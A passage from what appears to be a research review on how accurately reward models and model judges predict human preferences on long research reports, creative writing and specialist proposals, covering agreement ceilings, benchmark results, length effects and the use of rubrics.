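The generator's 65.7% accuracy is therefore 73% of the way from guessing to the ceiling in the coin-flip case, but only 37% of the way in the 83–17 case. It is also 6 to 12 points less accurate than a fourth expert would be. Its remaining errors could come mostly from ambiguous pairs, as Lv and colleagues conclude, or mostly from the model's own limitations.

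### What more votes would reveal

Three votes can come out only two ways, 3–0 or 2–1. How often each happens depends only on the average agreement, so both cases predict the same results. With five votes they predict different ones:

| Result | 83–17 case | Coin-flip case |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 57% | 57% |
| 2–1 | 43% | 43% |
| 5–0 | 39% | 46% |
| 4–1 | 41% | 18% |
| 3–2 | 20% | 36% |

(The experts were actually unanimous on 57.8% of the pairs. With exactly three votes per pair, that would mean 71.9% agreement, not 71.4%. Some pairs may have had more than three votes, and the difference changes the ceilings by less than a point.)

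Collecting two more votes on each of 500 pairs would take about 200 hours at 12 minutes per vote. These votes would easily be enough to tell the two cases apart, and would narrow the range if the truth lies between them.

An easier test, which needs no new votes, is to measure the rubric generator's accuracy on the pairs with 2–1 votes. In the coin-flip case, all of these pairs are evenly split, so no model can predict the majority's choice better than chance. In the 83–17 case, a perfect predictor would get 83% of them right. If the rubric generator were reliably better than chance on these pairs, the ceiling would have to be above 71.4%. However, Lv and colleagues report its accuracy only for all test pairs together.

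In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), five professional designers compared each pair of AI-generated posters, logos and other designs. They were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1%, and split 3–2 on 46.6%, so two designers agreed 57.6% of the time. From that figure alone, the highest possible accuracy at predicting one designer's vote could be anywhere from 57.6% to 69.5%. The low end applies if designers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, and the high end if every pair has an equally moderate favourite. Using the full set of five-vote splits narrows the range to between about 63% and 68.5%, still assuming independent votes. The data are therefore closer to a moderate favourite in every pair.

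### Estimating a ceiling from the votes it applies to

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues give a ceiling of 74.1%, which they describe as one designer's accuracy in predicting the majority of the other four. But their formula divides the number of votes for the more popular option by five, so each designer's own vote helps decide the majority they are supposed to predict. If the five designers had tossed coins, the formula would give a ceiling of 69%, even though nobody can predict a coin toss more than half the time. Leaving out the designer's own vote, and counting a 2–2 tie among the others as half right, reduces the 74.1% to about 60%.

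Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues also calculate a ceiling of 76.7% by assuming that a model gets every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and guesses on the 3–2 pairs. This assumption can make the ceiling too high. If the designers voted by tossing coins, it would again give a ceiling of 69%, because some pairs would split 5–0 or 4–1 by luck. It can also make the ceiling too low, since many 3–2 pairs may have a real favourite. The observed splits are compatible with a ceiling anywhere from about 70% to 81% for predicting the majority vote of five designers. A very good model might therefore legitimately score above 78%, although Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues consider any accuracy that high suspicious.

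*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), which compares language models with human annotators, uses a similar convention from neuroscience. It estimates the ceiling by comparing individual people's answers with everyone's combined answers, and notes that a model may exceed the estimate.

One solution is to divide the annotators into two groups. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) uses one group's labels to estimate the ceiling and the other's to test the model. The paper treats a score clearly above the ceiling as a warning that the estimate is too low, that the model has seen the test labels, or that the ceiling and the score were calculated in ways that don't match, rather than as evidence that the model is better than people. With only three votes per report, one group would have a single vote, so this method also works better with more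 votes.

### How a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) showed in simulations that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two simulated annotators sorted examples into two categories, with some randomness in each decision. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels and then always chose the likelier category. The model agreed with the annotators with a kappa of about 0.35, while they agreed with each other with a kappa of only 0.16. Random choices by either annotator can make the two disagree. The model makes no random choices, which removes one source of disagreement.

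The model also did well when the annotators had different standards. If one was stricter than the other, it learned a standard in between, which was closer to each annotator's standard than the two annotators' standards were to each other. A reward model trained on several people's labels can benefit in the same way, although the compromise it learns may not be what anyone wants.

Richie and colleagues then hid from the model some of the information the annotators used. A model that always chose the more likely category still beat the annotators' agreement in 26 of 27 combinations of settings. It lost only when the hidden information mattered most, the annotators were very consistent, and they shared the same standard. But the hidden factor was never more than half as important as the visible one, and a reward model for research reports could be missing much more. If experts notice a flawed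 legal argument that the model can't detect, they will agree about a report that the model misjudges.

Some model judges seem to agree with people about research reports more than people agree with each other. In *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts scored reports from four AI systems on each of 50 Chinese-language tasks. The automated judge matched the experts' preferences 71.3% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 68.4% of the time. With only 300 pairs of reports, the difference could be chance. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the judge matched the majority's preference on 73.5% of pairs, while people agreed with each other on 69.8%. This is weaker evidence because a majority is easier to predict than one person.

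Neither result shows that a judge has passed its accuracy ceiling or understands reports better than experts do. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a paper on measures of agreement, notes that models are often more consistent than human annotators but may repeat systematic biases. Because a model can be more consistent than people, the 71% agreement between professionals in GDPval is not a limit for its automated grader, which reached 66%.

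### If the votes are not independent

The ranges above assume that experts vote independently on each pair and that the model is given everything that affects their votes, apart from their individual tastes and mistakes. Lv and colleagues seem to have randomised the order of the reports once for each pair, rather than separately for each expert. If so, all three experts saw each pair in the same order. Suppose two reports are equally good but 70% of experts choose whichever is on the right. Two experts then agree 58% of the time, but a model that isn't given the order can't predict their votes with more than 50% accuracy. With enough pairs like this, the highest accuracy a model can reach could be below the rate at which experts agree.

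The quality checks may also have raised agreement. If an expert marked their confidence as low, the pair went to another round of judging. The researchers discarded pairs that had no majority after a fourth vote, and reviewed batches of labels with a kappa below 0.4. These are reasonable ways to get cleaner labels, but they can make the remaining pairs look more predictable than new ones would be.

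An upper limit is possible without assuming independence. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) assumes only that one annotator is at least as likely to be right when another annotator is right. For preferences, "right" can mean choosing the report that most experts prefer. With three annotators who agree 71.4% of the time, its formula limits their average accuracy to

√((3 + 6 × 0.714) / 9) = 90%

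This is also an upper limit on how often someone could predict a single vote by always naming the more popular report. It is higher than 82.7% because it allows for experts who make the same mistakes. It gives no lower limit, so it doesn't solve the problem of report order.

### What a ceiling says about learning

Preferences can be easy to learn even when the accuracy ceiling is low. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested reward learning on 300,000 simulated comparisons, with random noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels. A model that had learned the true preferences perfectly would match only 66.4% of these labels. Learning still followed the same kind of trend as without noise, though it seemed to need more comparisons. Noise that averages out during training still lowers the model's measured accuracy when the test labels are noisy.

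A high accuracy ceiling doesn't mean preferences are easy to learn. Suppose every expert judged reports by the same enormous list of special cases. They would always agree, so the ceiling would be 100%, but a model trained on a few thousand pairs might do little better than chance.

The gap between a model's accuracy and the ceiling doesn't show why the model makes errors. The rubric generator learned from about 4,500 pairs, so it may have needed more data. Researchers could check this by training it on a quarter, half and all of the pairs. If accuracy were still rising between half and all of them, ambiguous pairs couldn't explain all of its errors.

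The ceiling also depends on whether the model knows which expert is voting. The calculations above assume it doesn't. If experts who judged the same pair twice repeated their choice 80% of the time, a model that knew each expert's tastes could reach between 80% and 89% accuracy, by the same formula. But if experts reversed their own choices as often as they disagreed with each other, knowing who was voting wouldn't help. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a developer with only single anonymous votes did little better than chance at deciding whether to average out disagreement, learn individual preferences, or ask for more information.

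## How accurate are reward models and model judges on long and specialised outputs?

The rubric generator that Lv and colleagues trained matched the majority's choice on 65.7% of pairs of research reports, where the highest achievable score could be anywhere from 71% to 92%. On benchmarks of other long or specialised work, reward models and model judges score from about 50% to over 80%. These scores are hard to compare because guessing gets 50% right on some benchmarks and 25% on others, and the labels come from experts, forum voters or other language models.

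A low score can also mean that the model missed something people noticed, or that people were too divided for any model to predict their choices.

### Outputs of 9,000 tokens

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested model judges on outputs that average 9,250 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 7,000 English words. Outputs in the earlier benchmarks they list average between 94 and 446 tokens. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, combines six data sets with labels from people:

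| Output | Average length in tokens | Who supplied the labels | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports in Chinese | 18,013 | Three experts per report | Coverage, insight, following instructions, readability |
| Research reports in Chinese and English | 10,131 | Two annotators per report | Structure, presentation, bias |
| Surveys of computer science research | 28,758 | Two researchers per topic | Structure and content, ranked separately |
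| Creative writing | 3,509 | Professional evaluators | Creativity, style, emotional effect |
| Medical reviews | 4,764 | Eight graduate students per pair | Insight |
| Worked answers to problems | 3,053 | At least two annotators per answer | Whether the final answer is correct |

The worked answers test correctness, not preference, but they are useful for comparison because people's tastes don't affect the label.

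Eight judges took the test in four settings. They had either no help, a rubric, a reference (such as an expert's report or the correct answer), or both. The 32 combinations averaged 56.4%, and the best, Qwen3-Max with a reference, got 67.4%. Averaging over the eight judges gives these accuracies for each task:

| Output | No help | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports in Chinese | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
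| Reports in Chinese and English | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Surveys, structure | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 48.7% |
| Surveys, content | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 53.4% |
| Creative writing | 57.7% | 57.8% | – | – |
| Medical reviews | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| Worked answers | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 78.4% |

Giving the judge a reference raised overall average accuracy from 53.3% to 58.7%, but most of that gain came from the worked answers, where the judge only has to compare the answer with the correct one. On the other tasks with references, the gain averaged about 2 points. A rubric helped most with the Chinese reports, but lowered accuracy on the content of surveys and on medical reviews.

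Chen and colleagues compare these results with a guessing rate of 50%, but a judge can score below 50% and still be better than a guesser. For research reports, each judge scores one report at a time, and the higher-scoring report counts as its choice. Refusals and reports too long for the judge to process count as errors, as do ties unless the annotators' scores also tie. Without help, Qwen3-32B got only 39% on the reports in Chinese and English, even though its scores correlated positively with the annotators' scores (0.34). It probably ranked reports better than chance but gave many of them the same score.

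Ties can also make rubrics look more useful than they are. With a rubric, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the Chinese reports rose from 38% to 69%, but its correlation with the experts' scores rose only from 0.28 to 0.41. A weighted average of several criteria rarely produces a tie, so part of the gain in accuracy probably came from having fewer ties.

These Chinese reports come from DeepResearch Bench, where experts agreed with each other 68.4% of the time. The average judge with a rubric matched the experts' combined scores about as often (70.8%), so disagreement among the experts could explain much of its remaining error.

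### Judges that change their minds and judges that don't

For creative writing and medical reviews, Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. GPT-4o-mini chose whichever text was in the same position both times for 78.7% of the creative writing pairs. A judge that does this is right once and wrong once, so its accuracy on those pairs is exactly 50%. This makes it possible to work out how accurate it was on the rest:

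overall accuracy = ½ × (share of pairs where the order decided) + (accuracy on the rest) × (share of the rest)

| Judge and output | Order decided | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, creative writing | 62.0% | 58.4% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6, creative writing | 10.6% | 55.9% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, medical reviews | 55.6% | 41.1% | 30% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 have similar overall accuracy as judges but different problems. DeepSeek's choice depended on the order of the two outputs for most pairs, but it agreed with people fairly often on the rest. Kimi made the same choice in both orders for almost every pair, but its choices were only weakly related to people's.

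When GPT-5.2 chose consistently between medical reviews, its choices mostly disagreed with the graduate students'. There were only about 40 such pairs, and those the students considered tied count as errors, but random guessing would rarely do this badly. GPT-5.2 was evidently responding to some difference between the reviews but weighting it differently from the students, which a longer context window wouldn't fix.

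In other cases the judge missed a flaw. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. A report of about 12,000 tokens covered the software at length and gave only a few sentences to the uncertain orientation. People gave it 5.87 out of 10, and Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26. Scoring every report highly would do no harm, but Chen and colleagues suggest that judges mistake broad coverage for a good answer.

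### Picking the best of four

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, found much higher accuracy on responses that average about 3,000 tokens. In four of the benchmark's five parts, a model picks the best of four responses, so guessing gets 25%. The fifth part, mathematics, has only two responses, so guessing gets 50%. A standard reward model with only 3 billion parameters scored highest, at 74.9%, just ahead of two model judges, GPT-4.1 (74.6%) and Claude Opus 4 (74.4%).

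A model gets a set of four right only if it ranks the best response above all three others. A model that does this for 75% of sets gets between 75% and 92% of the individual pairs right, depending on how much its mistakes cluster in the same sets. Even the low end of that range is far above the 56% average on LongJudgeBench.

The labels probably explain much of the difference. Except in mathematics, they came from language models. GPT-4o wrote criteria for each request and scored the responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then confirmed that the chosen response was clearly better than the other three. This removed the close comparisons that make human preferences hard to predict. Many of the chosen responses also came from large proprietary models, while most of the rejected ones came from smaller models.

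Because of these labels, the benchmark partly measures how often a model agrees with GPT-4o and Gemini. It may also reward models for preferring longer responses, since the chosen responses in chat and writing were about a third longer than the rejected ones. Huang and colleagues reasonably argue that detail is often useful in a long response, but a model could still score well without judging much besides length.

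GPT-4o got only 60.9%, the lowest score of the 22 models listed. When it picked directly from four responses, it often disagreed with labels initially based on its own scores. A model judge's preferences can therefore depend heavily on how it is asked to judge, even when the responses are the same. Judges were much less accurate when they scored responses one at a time. GPT-4.1 fell from 74.6% to 53.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 73.6% to 40.8%, largely because they often gave tied scores.

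Huang and colleagues' table gives little support to their conclusion that reward models do significantly worse on long outputs. The 22 models average 70.2% on the long benchmark and 71.8% on RewardBench 2, where responses average 312 tokens and most tasks also involve picking one of four responses. The leading model gets 74.9% on both. The models score much higher on the original RewardBench, between 84% and 95%, but there they choose between only two responses, so guessing gets 50%.

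The mathematics results show the models' limits more clearly because each answer is either right or wrong. Most standard reward models scored around 70%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can write out its reasoning before choosing, scored 90.2%.

### Creative writing without errors

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested what reward models can still detect in texts without plain mistakes. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts in English and Chinese, including stories, poems, speeches and advertisements. They removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request, and avoided pairs that differed greatly in length. In the part of the data that LongJudgeBench uses, the median text has about 2,200 tokens.

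Eleven evaluators scored the texts from 0 to 3 after eight hours of training. Guessing gets 50%.

| Type of model | Models tested | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest result in either language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% and 62.6% |
| Reward models that write out reasoning first | 3 | about 65% | 50.3% and 81.8% |
| Model judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0% and 68.7% |

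Ying and colleagues tested four standard reward models. One scored 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs, which is more than luck can explain, so their description of the standard models as no better than chance is true of only some of them. Another was built for mathematics, so its poor result is weak evidence about reward models in general. Two rows of the English results are almost identical, which looks like a copying error.

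The 81.8% is the best model's result in its better language. Another reasoning reward model of the same size, from the same series, got 56.8% in English. Reasoning made no consistent difference among the model judges either. For example, OpenAI's o3 got 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason at length, got 68.7%. The best reward model's training or base model seems to matter more than whether it reasons.

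Accuracy also varied widely between genres, which Ying and colleagues take as a sign that models rely on superficial rules for each genre. Some of the variation comes from small samples. The results for Chinese poetry range from 18% to 90%, but most of the percentages are consistent with a total of only 11 pairs. A model guessing at random on 11 pairs would get 2 or fewer right, or 9 or more, about 7% of the time.

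It's hard to know how much better a model could do. Pairs were included only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, but two of any three will always agree if nobody gives a tied score. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee that annotators share a taste models can learn, although the required difference in scores helps. They must share some taste, or no model could reach 82%. o3 scored 42.0% on 600 Chinese pairs, which is too far below 50% to be luck, so its preferences probably ran against the annotators'.

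### Stories and forum votes

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) got much better results with stories that people had written for a Reddit forum. The stories average 550 words, and a story counts as preferred if it got clearly more votes. They required the preferred story to be the more recent one, so that it hadn't had more time to collect votes. They also balanced the data so that longer stories won about as often as shorter ones.

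Reward models trained on 43,827 of these pairs reached 78% accuracy on 2,480 new ones. The best model judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73% without training on any of the pairs. A trained model that wrote out its reasoning before choosing reached 72%, which is another reason to doubt that reasoning explains the best result on WritingPreferenceBench.

Selecting the training data carefully mattered more than having more of it. When Fein and colleagues trained a small reward model on 395,000 pairs that ignored when people posted the stories, its accuracy levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that accounted for posting time but not length, it levelled off at 70% and strongly favoured longer stories. Both versions did worse than the same model trained on the much smaller, carefully selected set.

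*LitBench* then tested the reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the reward model picked the best and worst, and 10 to 13 crowd workers compared each pair. The workers chose the reward model's top pick only 56.4% of the time. The paper's first version (2025) reported 57% for the top pick and 41% for the other story, and described this as a 40% disagreement rate. It also reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the new stories.

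| | WritingPreferenceBench | LitBench, forum stories | LitBench, new stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Language models | People | Language models |
| Readers | Trained evaluators | Forum voters | Crowd workers |
| Trained on similar pairs | No | Yes | No |
| Standard reward models' accuracy | 52.7% on average | 78% for the best | 56.4% of votes |

The trained reward model scores highly on forum stories partly because it was trained on votes from the same forum and learned what this audience likes. Fein and colleagues noticed that winning stories often had a twist or surprising humour. On five other sets of writing comparisons, many involving edited AI text, the same model's accuracy ranged from 47% to 67%. Similarly, in WorldPM, a model trained on Reddit votes predicted chatbot users' choices only slightly better than chance.

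But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no such training and still got 73% on the forum stories, so those pairs must be easier to judge. This is probably because people's stories vary more in skill than stories by one or two language models, and because the winner needed a clear lead in votes. Both the trained model and Claude did much worse on pairs without these advantages.

The reward model could have ranked every pair the way most readers did and still got 56.4%, if about 56% of readers preferred the higher-scored story each time. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the model was wrong about 44% of the pairs. Each pair had at least 10 votes, so counting how often the majority preferred the higher-scored story could separate the model's errors from differences in taste. Still, each pair contained the model's highest- and lowest-scored stories out of 64, which should have been easy to tell apart.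 In the Bradley-Terry model, a 56.4% chance of being preferred corresponds to a gap of only 0.26 points.

### Research proposals on AI safety

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, studied work that only specialists can judge well. (An unrelated benchmark for AI-generated designs has the same name.) Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals on AI safety, starting from human-written ones of about 700 words, so the proposals are not especially long. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal, discussed it in two pairs, and then revised their scores.

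Before the discussions, researchers agreed on the better proposal only 53% of the time. If they judged independently, the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting one researcher's choice is between 53% and 62%. Labels like these are therefore a weak test of a model's judgement.

Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the 92 pairs where one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least 2 points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%, according to their summary of the study.

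Discussion alone didn't raise agreement. Across all levels of confidence, agreement with researchers in the other discussion pair was 53% before discussion and 49% after. It rose to 68% only among strongly confident judgements, a figure based on 65 comparisons.

Nineteen models scored between about 41% and 60%, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. If the 19 models had guessed independently, the top score would typically also have been about 60%. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which suggests that its top score was not just luck, but this evidence comes from the same 92 pairs.

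Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Model judges come closer to human judgments on some other professional work. GDPval's automated grader, for example, agreed with professionals only 5 percentage points less often than they agreed with each other.

One cause of the models' errors seems fixable. Each proposal answers a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. But when both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations still relied on that in 42% of cases. Fable 5 got 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions right, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 pairs with the same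 question right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by an average of 17 points.

Other errors come from the target. The researchers recorded their discussions, and a language model sorted the causes of disagreement:

| Cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will work | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, novelty and feasibility | 21% |
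| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answers the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, unclear text or missing knowledge, which more time might fix. A commenter on the forum post about the benchmark calculated that the researchers spent about 10 minutes per proposal, including discussion, and noted that the models couldn't search the web. But 44% of the disagreements came from different expectations or priorities. More reading time wouldn't necessarily resolve those, and a model can't predict them unless it is told whose judgement to match.

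A larger benchmark would make small differences between models easier to see. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to a conference and uses the reviewers' soundness scores as labels. With that many items, the margin of error for a model's accuracy would be about 3 percentage points. Whether a method is sound is also closer to a factual question than which project someone would rather see done.

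### Does accuracy fall with length?

Comparing the benchmarks with each other doesn't reveal a steady decline:

| Benchmark | Typical length | Labels | Guessing | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | 550 words | Forum votes | 50% | 78% |
| TASTE | Based on proposals of about 700 words | Safety researchers | 50% | 60% |
| WritingPreferenceBench | About 2,200 tokens | Trained evaluators | 50% | 82% |
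| Long-form RewardBench | About 3,000 tokens | Mostly language models | 25%, or 50% for mathematics | 75% |
| LongJudgeBench | 9,250 tokens | Experts and other annotators | 50%, or less if the judge gives ties | 67% |

The longest outputs have one of the lowest results, but the short proposals in TASTE have the lowest, and the source of the labels differs between rows.

Within each data set, Chen and colleagues sorted the outputs into four equal groups by length and tested four of the stronger judges without rubrics or references. Accuracy generally fell with length for the reports in Chinese and English, the surveys and the worked answers, though for the reports in Chinese it peaked in the second-shortest group. It didn't fall for creative writing, where some judges did better on longer texts. Medical reviews showed no clear pattern, but there were only 90 pairs of them, or about 22 per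 group, so the accuracy measured for each group could be off by 20 points.

Even where accuracy fell, length may not be the cause. Each survey topic has one survey by people (about 23,000 tokens), two by elaborate AI systems (42,000 and 47,000), and one by a simple AI system (2,000). The shorter pairs therefore mostly include the simple system's survey, which is probably easy to recognise as the worst. The longest pairs are mostly the two elaborate AI surveys, which may be hard to tell apart at any length. Similarly, longer worked answers may belong to harder problems.

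Huang and colleagues ran a better-controlled test by planting errors. They had Gemini 2.5 answer each of 100 requests at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then made two copies of each response, inserting a false statement in one and a similar but true statement at the same place in the other. A second version of the test used harmful and harmless statements. They varied where the statements were inserted to make 7,200 pairs in which a model should always prefer the copy without the error.

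GPT-4o was fairly accurate on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally fell as responses got longer. It also missed more errors in the middle than near the beginning or end. A standard 8-billion-parameter reward model was much less sensitive to length, but did better when the error was near the end. Differences in taste can't explain these results, because the two copies of each response differ only in whether the inserted text is true or harmless. At least for GPT-4o, length itself made errors harder to detect.

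A further experiment by Huang and colleagues helps show whether reward models need long training examples. They divided 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by length and trained separate models on each. Standard reward models did about equally well on the benchmark whichever group they had trained on, while models that write out their judgements tended to do better after training on longer texts. The result for standard reward models fits the optimistic view that people want much the same things from short and long outputs. But the labels again came from language models, which may apply the same criteria at every length even if people don't.

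The planted-error test covered only two models, both from 2024, and stopped at 8,000 tokens, which is shorter than the average output in LongJudgeBench. Newer models may no longer have this problem. Researchers could repeat the test on current models and longer reports without paying anyone to read them, because the correct choice is known in advance.

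## Do rubrics, reference answers or personal models make preferences easier to learn?

People's overall preferences between two reports are hard for a reward model to learn because each label combines their views on accuracy, depth, style and everything else. Developers can make the task easier by having people judge one criterion at a time, giving a model judge a correct answer to compare with, or predicting one person's choices instead of everyone's. Each of these can raise agreement or accuracy, but sometimes only because the easier task leaves out part of what people care about.

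### Judging one criterion at a time

Researchers were already recommending judging answers on separate criteria when language models could write only a few hundred words at a time. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) had experts in seven fields compare pairs of answers and explain their choices, spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. In the four fields with more than one expert, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history.

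The explanations suggested that experts often disagreed because they valued different qualities, some of which conflict, such as completeness and conciseness. Xu and colleagues concluded that an overall score isn't meaningful and that evaluators should ask about factuality, completeness and ease of understanding separately. They didn't test whether experts agree more when asked about each quality separately.

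Even perfect agreement on every criterion wouldn't guarantee agreement on the better report. Suppose two readers give two reports identical marks out of 10, but Reader 1 gives accuracy 70% of the weight and Reader 2 gives it 40%:

| Report | Accuracy | Readability | Reader 1's total | Reader 2's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

Reader 1 chooses A and Reader 2 chooses B. Anyone who gives accuracy more than 60% of the weight will choose A. If a developer writes a rubric with equal weights, B wins 7 to 6.5, so the developer has sided with Reader 2, perhaps without noticing.

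Splitting the verdict still helps here because it shows that the readers disagree only about how much accuracy matters. A model could learn the marks from both readers' data and would then need only one more number for each reader, the weight that reader gives to accuracy. But if the developer measures success by agreement on the marks, the results won't show that the readers want different reports.

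Weights may also be too simple. A rubric score is usually the total points for the criteria an output meets, divided by the maximum. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that this assumes each criterion contributes independently and linearly. Someone might care about a report's readability only if its facts are right, and no fixed number of points for readability can represent that.

### Standards that other experts can apply

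In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts can apply standards that they didn't write. The researchers work at Forum AI, which builds automated judges from such standards. They spent several hundred hours interviewing senior practitioners in various fields about how they evaluate AI responses, and developed standards for AI answers about the news. Two other experts then applied the standards independently to new examples:

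| What the experts decided | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Which of six types a source belongs to, such as scholarly or journalistic | 0.83 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 |
| Which way the answer leans, if it isn't neutral | 0.65 |

The experts agreed with each other much more than annotators usually agree about which research report is better, but they were answering much narrower questions. Whether a source is a newspaper or a think tank is close to a matter of fact, and it is a small part of what makes an answer good. No experts labelled the same examples without the standards, so it isn't clear how much the standards raised agreement.

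Neutrality is a harder test because people often disagree about it. The standard is a flowchart in which the expert identifies the type of request, then follows the rules for that type. For example, if a user asks for the case for one side, a one-sided answer counts as neutral. So a judgement can depend on context in a way that a sum of points can't represent, but still be simple enough for two people to apply consistently.

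The agreement shows that the experts could apply the same definition of neutrality, but they might not have chosen it themselves. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere and that another panel might produce different labels. When experts still disagreed about an example, a larger group discussed it and, if necessary, took a majority vote, which gives a model a clear target by overruling the minority.

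Goldfarb and colleagues also built an automated judge that used the standards, and compared it with judges that two AI coding agents designed without them. The judge with the standards agreed with the experts about which sources were bad with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for the other two. The experts' definition of a bad source included all commercial content, which the agents had no way of knowing, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that the agents had poor judgement.

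Even when the judge had the standards, its scores for the sourcing of whole answers had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores. Each of these scores is an average over the answer's sources. If most answers have similar averages, a few errors on individual sources can easily change which answer scores higher.

Developers would need new rubrics for each field, and specialists seem to prefer rubrics adapted to their own. In *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written literature surveys, experts choosing among three rubrics picked the one adapted to their field 85% of the time. Rubrics for specialised work therefore take a lot of work to develop, although developers can reuse each one for many outputs.

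### When criteria don't help

Experts can also disagree about single criteria. In *Exposía* (2026), a study of academic writing, two instructors independently graded each student's research proposal on 36 criteria, and each student's review of another proposal on 24 more. Their marks were usually close, but mostly because many pieces of work got similar marks. After correction for chance, agreement was low, with an average alpha of 0.2. For the proposals, agreement was lowest on criteria about content, such as motivation and methodology.

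Model judges disagree about individual criteria too. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judges gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criteria for research reports, a kappa of 0.53. They agreed most about the weakest of three systems and least about the strongest, just as people in several studies agreed more about bad work than good work.

People may not judge the criteria separately. In *SurveyLens*, experts' preferences for a survey's outline matched their preferences for its content 69% of the time, but matched their preferences for its references only 58% of the time. The researchers suspect that clear headings influenced how the experts judged the content, but someone who organises a survey well may also write better content.

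Yang and colleagues' study of legal work is the best direct comparison of rubrics with overall choices. It used outputs at three intended levels of quality. The 51 lawyers chose the better of two outputs on some tasks, and on others they scored each output with a rubric that legal experts had written for the task.

| | Choosing the better output | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Output with the higher intended quality came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
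| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

When Yang and colleagues compared outputs of different quality on one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties, so the rubrics missed much of what distinguished the outputs. This could be because experienced lawyers recognise qualities that are hard to write down, such as persuasiveness. But the researchers had created the differences in quality by asking an AI model for different degrees of depth, precision and nuance. The rubrics weren't designed to measure those differences, so other rubrics might do better.

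The lawyers may also have relied on length, because the better outputs tended to be longer. In 300 further comparisons, Yang and colleagues reversed which output was longer. They estimate that length was linked to about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Without that share, the lawyers would have chosen the intended output about 56% of the time, hardly more often than with the rubrics. This comparison may be too harsh on the lawyers, because good legal work often needs extra length to cover exceptions, and length may have affected the rubric scores too.

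The rubrics took more than twice as long per judgement and identified the intended order less often, though it isn't clear that the lawyers' overall choices measured quality much better. But the rubrics record which criteria an output failed, which a single choice doesn't.

A developer can also learn the rubric from people's overall choices, as Lv and colleagues did for research reports. The developer then uses the criteria to predict the original preference instead of replacing it.

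### Giving the judge a correct answer

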